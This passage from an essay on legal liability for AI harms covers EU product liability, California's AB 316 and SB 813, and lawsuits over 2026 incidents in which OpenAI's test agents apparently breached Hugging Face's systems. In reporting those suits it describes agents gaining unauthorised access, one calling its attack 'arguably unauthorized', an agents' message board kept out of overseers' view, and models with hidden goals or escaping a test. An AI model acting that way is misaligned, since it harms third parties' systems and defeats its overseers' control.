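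The defence may also be narrower than Birch would hope. In 2001 England's High Court considered the same defence, under the previous directive, in a case brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. No test was available when some of them received the blood, but doctors knew that some blood carried the virus. The judge ruled that a producer can't use the defence once the risk is known, even if it can't tell which bags are infected. If courts in the European Union reasoned this way, a developer that had warned publicly about hidden flaws in AI models might lose the defence. But a hidden goal in a model isn't quite like a known virus, so a court might deny the defence only if the warning had covered that particular kind of flaw.

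The defence may weaken over time. The directive also refers to knowledge available while a product remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes the time when the manufacturer can still supply updates. If researchers published a test for the flaw six months after Birch's release, Birch would probably have to use it. A company also cannot avoid liability by saying that the defect appeared later, if it came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety.

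Countries can also remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that hold producers liable for undiscoverable defects, such as those Finland and Luxembourg had under the old rules, or introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

The directive would not have compensated Hugging Face, because only people can claim under it, not companies. They can claim only for death or injury, damaged property that isn't used exclusively for work, and lost data that isn't used for work. The patients in the Birch example could therefore claim for their injuries, but the hospital couldn't claim for its computers. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never marketed the product or put it into service, which would help a developer whose unreleased model escaped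 from a test.

A companion proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. It would have made claims based on fault easier to win by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own law, although Europe has a common rule for some harmful results.

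In the United States, it is still disputed whether AI software is a product. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in Field's words (*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The company was still seeking dismissal in late November, according to Mathur-Ashton (*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

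### Two California laws

California's AB 316 removes one defense without making liability strict. Under its text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others share the fault.

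This is a legal answer to the responsibility gap, because a company can't avoid a claim by blaming its software. Birch could still argue that nobody could have foreseen its system's flaw, and Anthropic could still argue that Irregular was partly at fault for the test environments. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought it was unclear how courts would interpret the law. If an engineer testifies that the agent did something no one had imagined, that testimony can support both the forbidden argument that the agent acted autonomously and the permitted argument that its behavior was unforeseeable.

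Another California law, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deals with evidence of effort. Its sponsor called it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent safety assessments (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. Developers may pay these auditors but can't make the fee depend on the result.

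An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Under the final version, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed the approved standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm. No company has to undergo an audit, and none is liable solely because it failed to meet a standard.

The compromise rewards effort a little. Birch could show a jury its audit as evidence of care, but the patients' lawyers could answer that the auditors had missed something obvious. A full defence would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, but it would also have left patients without compensation whenever a certified system hurt them and encouraged developers to do little beyond what the auditors checked.

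### Probes and lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

American officials have mostly used laws on consumer protection and unfair business practices to respond to the attack on Hugging Face, asking courts to order changes in OpenAI's conduct. Unlike a claim for damages, this approach lets officials object to a dangerous practice before it harms more people. In principle, they could even use it against Cedar.

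In August a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the attack until it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August, and MLex (2026) reports that he wants to know whether the company's safety controls broke the state's consumer protection laws. The Iowa Attorney General's office described the states' complaint as OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure the safety of its products. These accusations are very different morally, because a company that can't make its product safe may have tried hard, while one that won't has not. But either gives officials who want to stop a danger enough reason to act.

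On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. LASST claims that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not compensation. LASST was not a victim of the hack, and Hugging Face has not joined the case (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit" (*OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack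 of Hugging Face*).

The claim about knowledge could be difficult to prove. An agent that writes that its attack is "arguably unauthorized" may seem to know what it is doing, but a court may not accept that software can know anything in the legal sense, or that its knowledge counts as the company's. Wilful blindness avoids this problem because it concerns what people knew. LASST would have to show that staff suspected what was happening and chose not to find out, which is a legal version of culpable ignorance. The warnings of May and June help its case, though they were spread among different teams.

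Florida has asked for the most drastic remedy. It sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. In September it cited the hacking incidents when it requested a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, but *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that their suits concern ChatGPT's design and safety marketing.

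California's own suit, filed on 16 November, claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This comes close to the question of whether OpenAI should have taken the risk at all, which negligence claims seldom raise.

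Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses OpenAI of carelessness. He claims that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and notes his point that OpenAI itself had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

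OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hand would not have accepted this defense from the tug owners. OpenAI would have a better defense if it could show that nobody knew how to prevent the attack, but the monitors it left unused are evidence against that.

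The suit may discourage openness. Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents, but according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI itself reported those incidents to his office. Other developers may conclude that they are safer not looking for incidents. The claim about misleading statements has a similar drawback, since companies can reduce their exposure to such claims by promising nothing about their testing. Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring every developer to look for incidents and report them.

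The financial penalty could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would come to $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently. The state's demands for changed practices and forfeited profits matter more. IBTimes UK reported in November that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

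### Legal liability and moral blame

The invented companies show how far legal results can differ from moral judgments. The table covers the case where Birch's remaining risk was small enough to be worth taking.

| Company | Damages for negligence | Damages under strict liability | Court order to change its practices | Blame for carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No | No | Unlikely | No |
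| Birch | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Cedar | No | No | Possible | Yes |
| Dogwood | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes |

When a court holds Birch strictly liable, it decides that Birch should bear the loss, without having to find Birch at fault. An insurer could pay the damages for either Birch or Dogwood, but this would not make Dogwood's managers any less blameworthy.

A finding of negligence is stronger evidence of blame, but it doesn't prove it, because courts judge people by what a reasonable person would have done, not by what they were capable of. In 1837 an English court heard the case of a farmer called Menlove, who had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that the stack might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held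 him to the standard of a prudent man. Someone too foolish to understand the danger would also have been liable, though less to blame. Likewise, a frontier developer can't defend itself in court by saying it tried its best if a reasonable developer would have done better.

A company that escapes liability has not necessarily behaved well. Cedar is one example, and others may escape because their victims sue too late or can't prove causation. Under the European Union's directive, most claims expire ten years after the product reaches the market. A company can also settle a case without admitting anything.

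The evidence a court gathers may reveal more about blame than its judgment does. METR's investigators could examine only what OpenAI allowed, but a judge can order a company to hand over its records and its managers to testify under oath. If LASST or California reaches that stage, the public may learn who knew about the agents' message board and why the tests continued.
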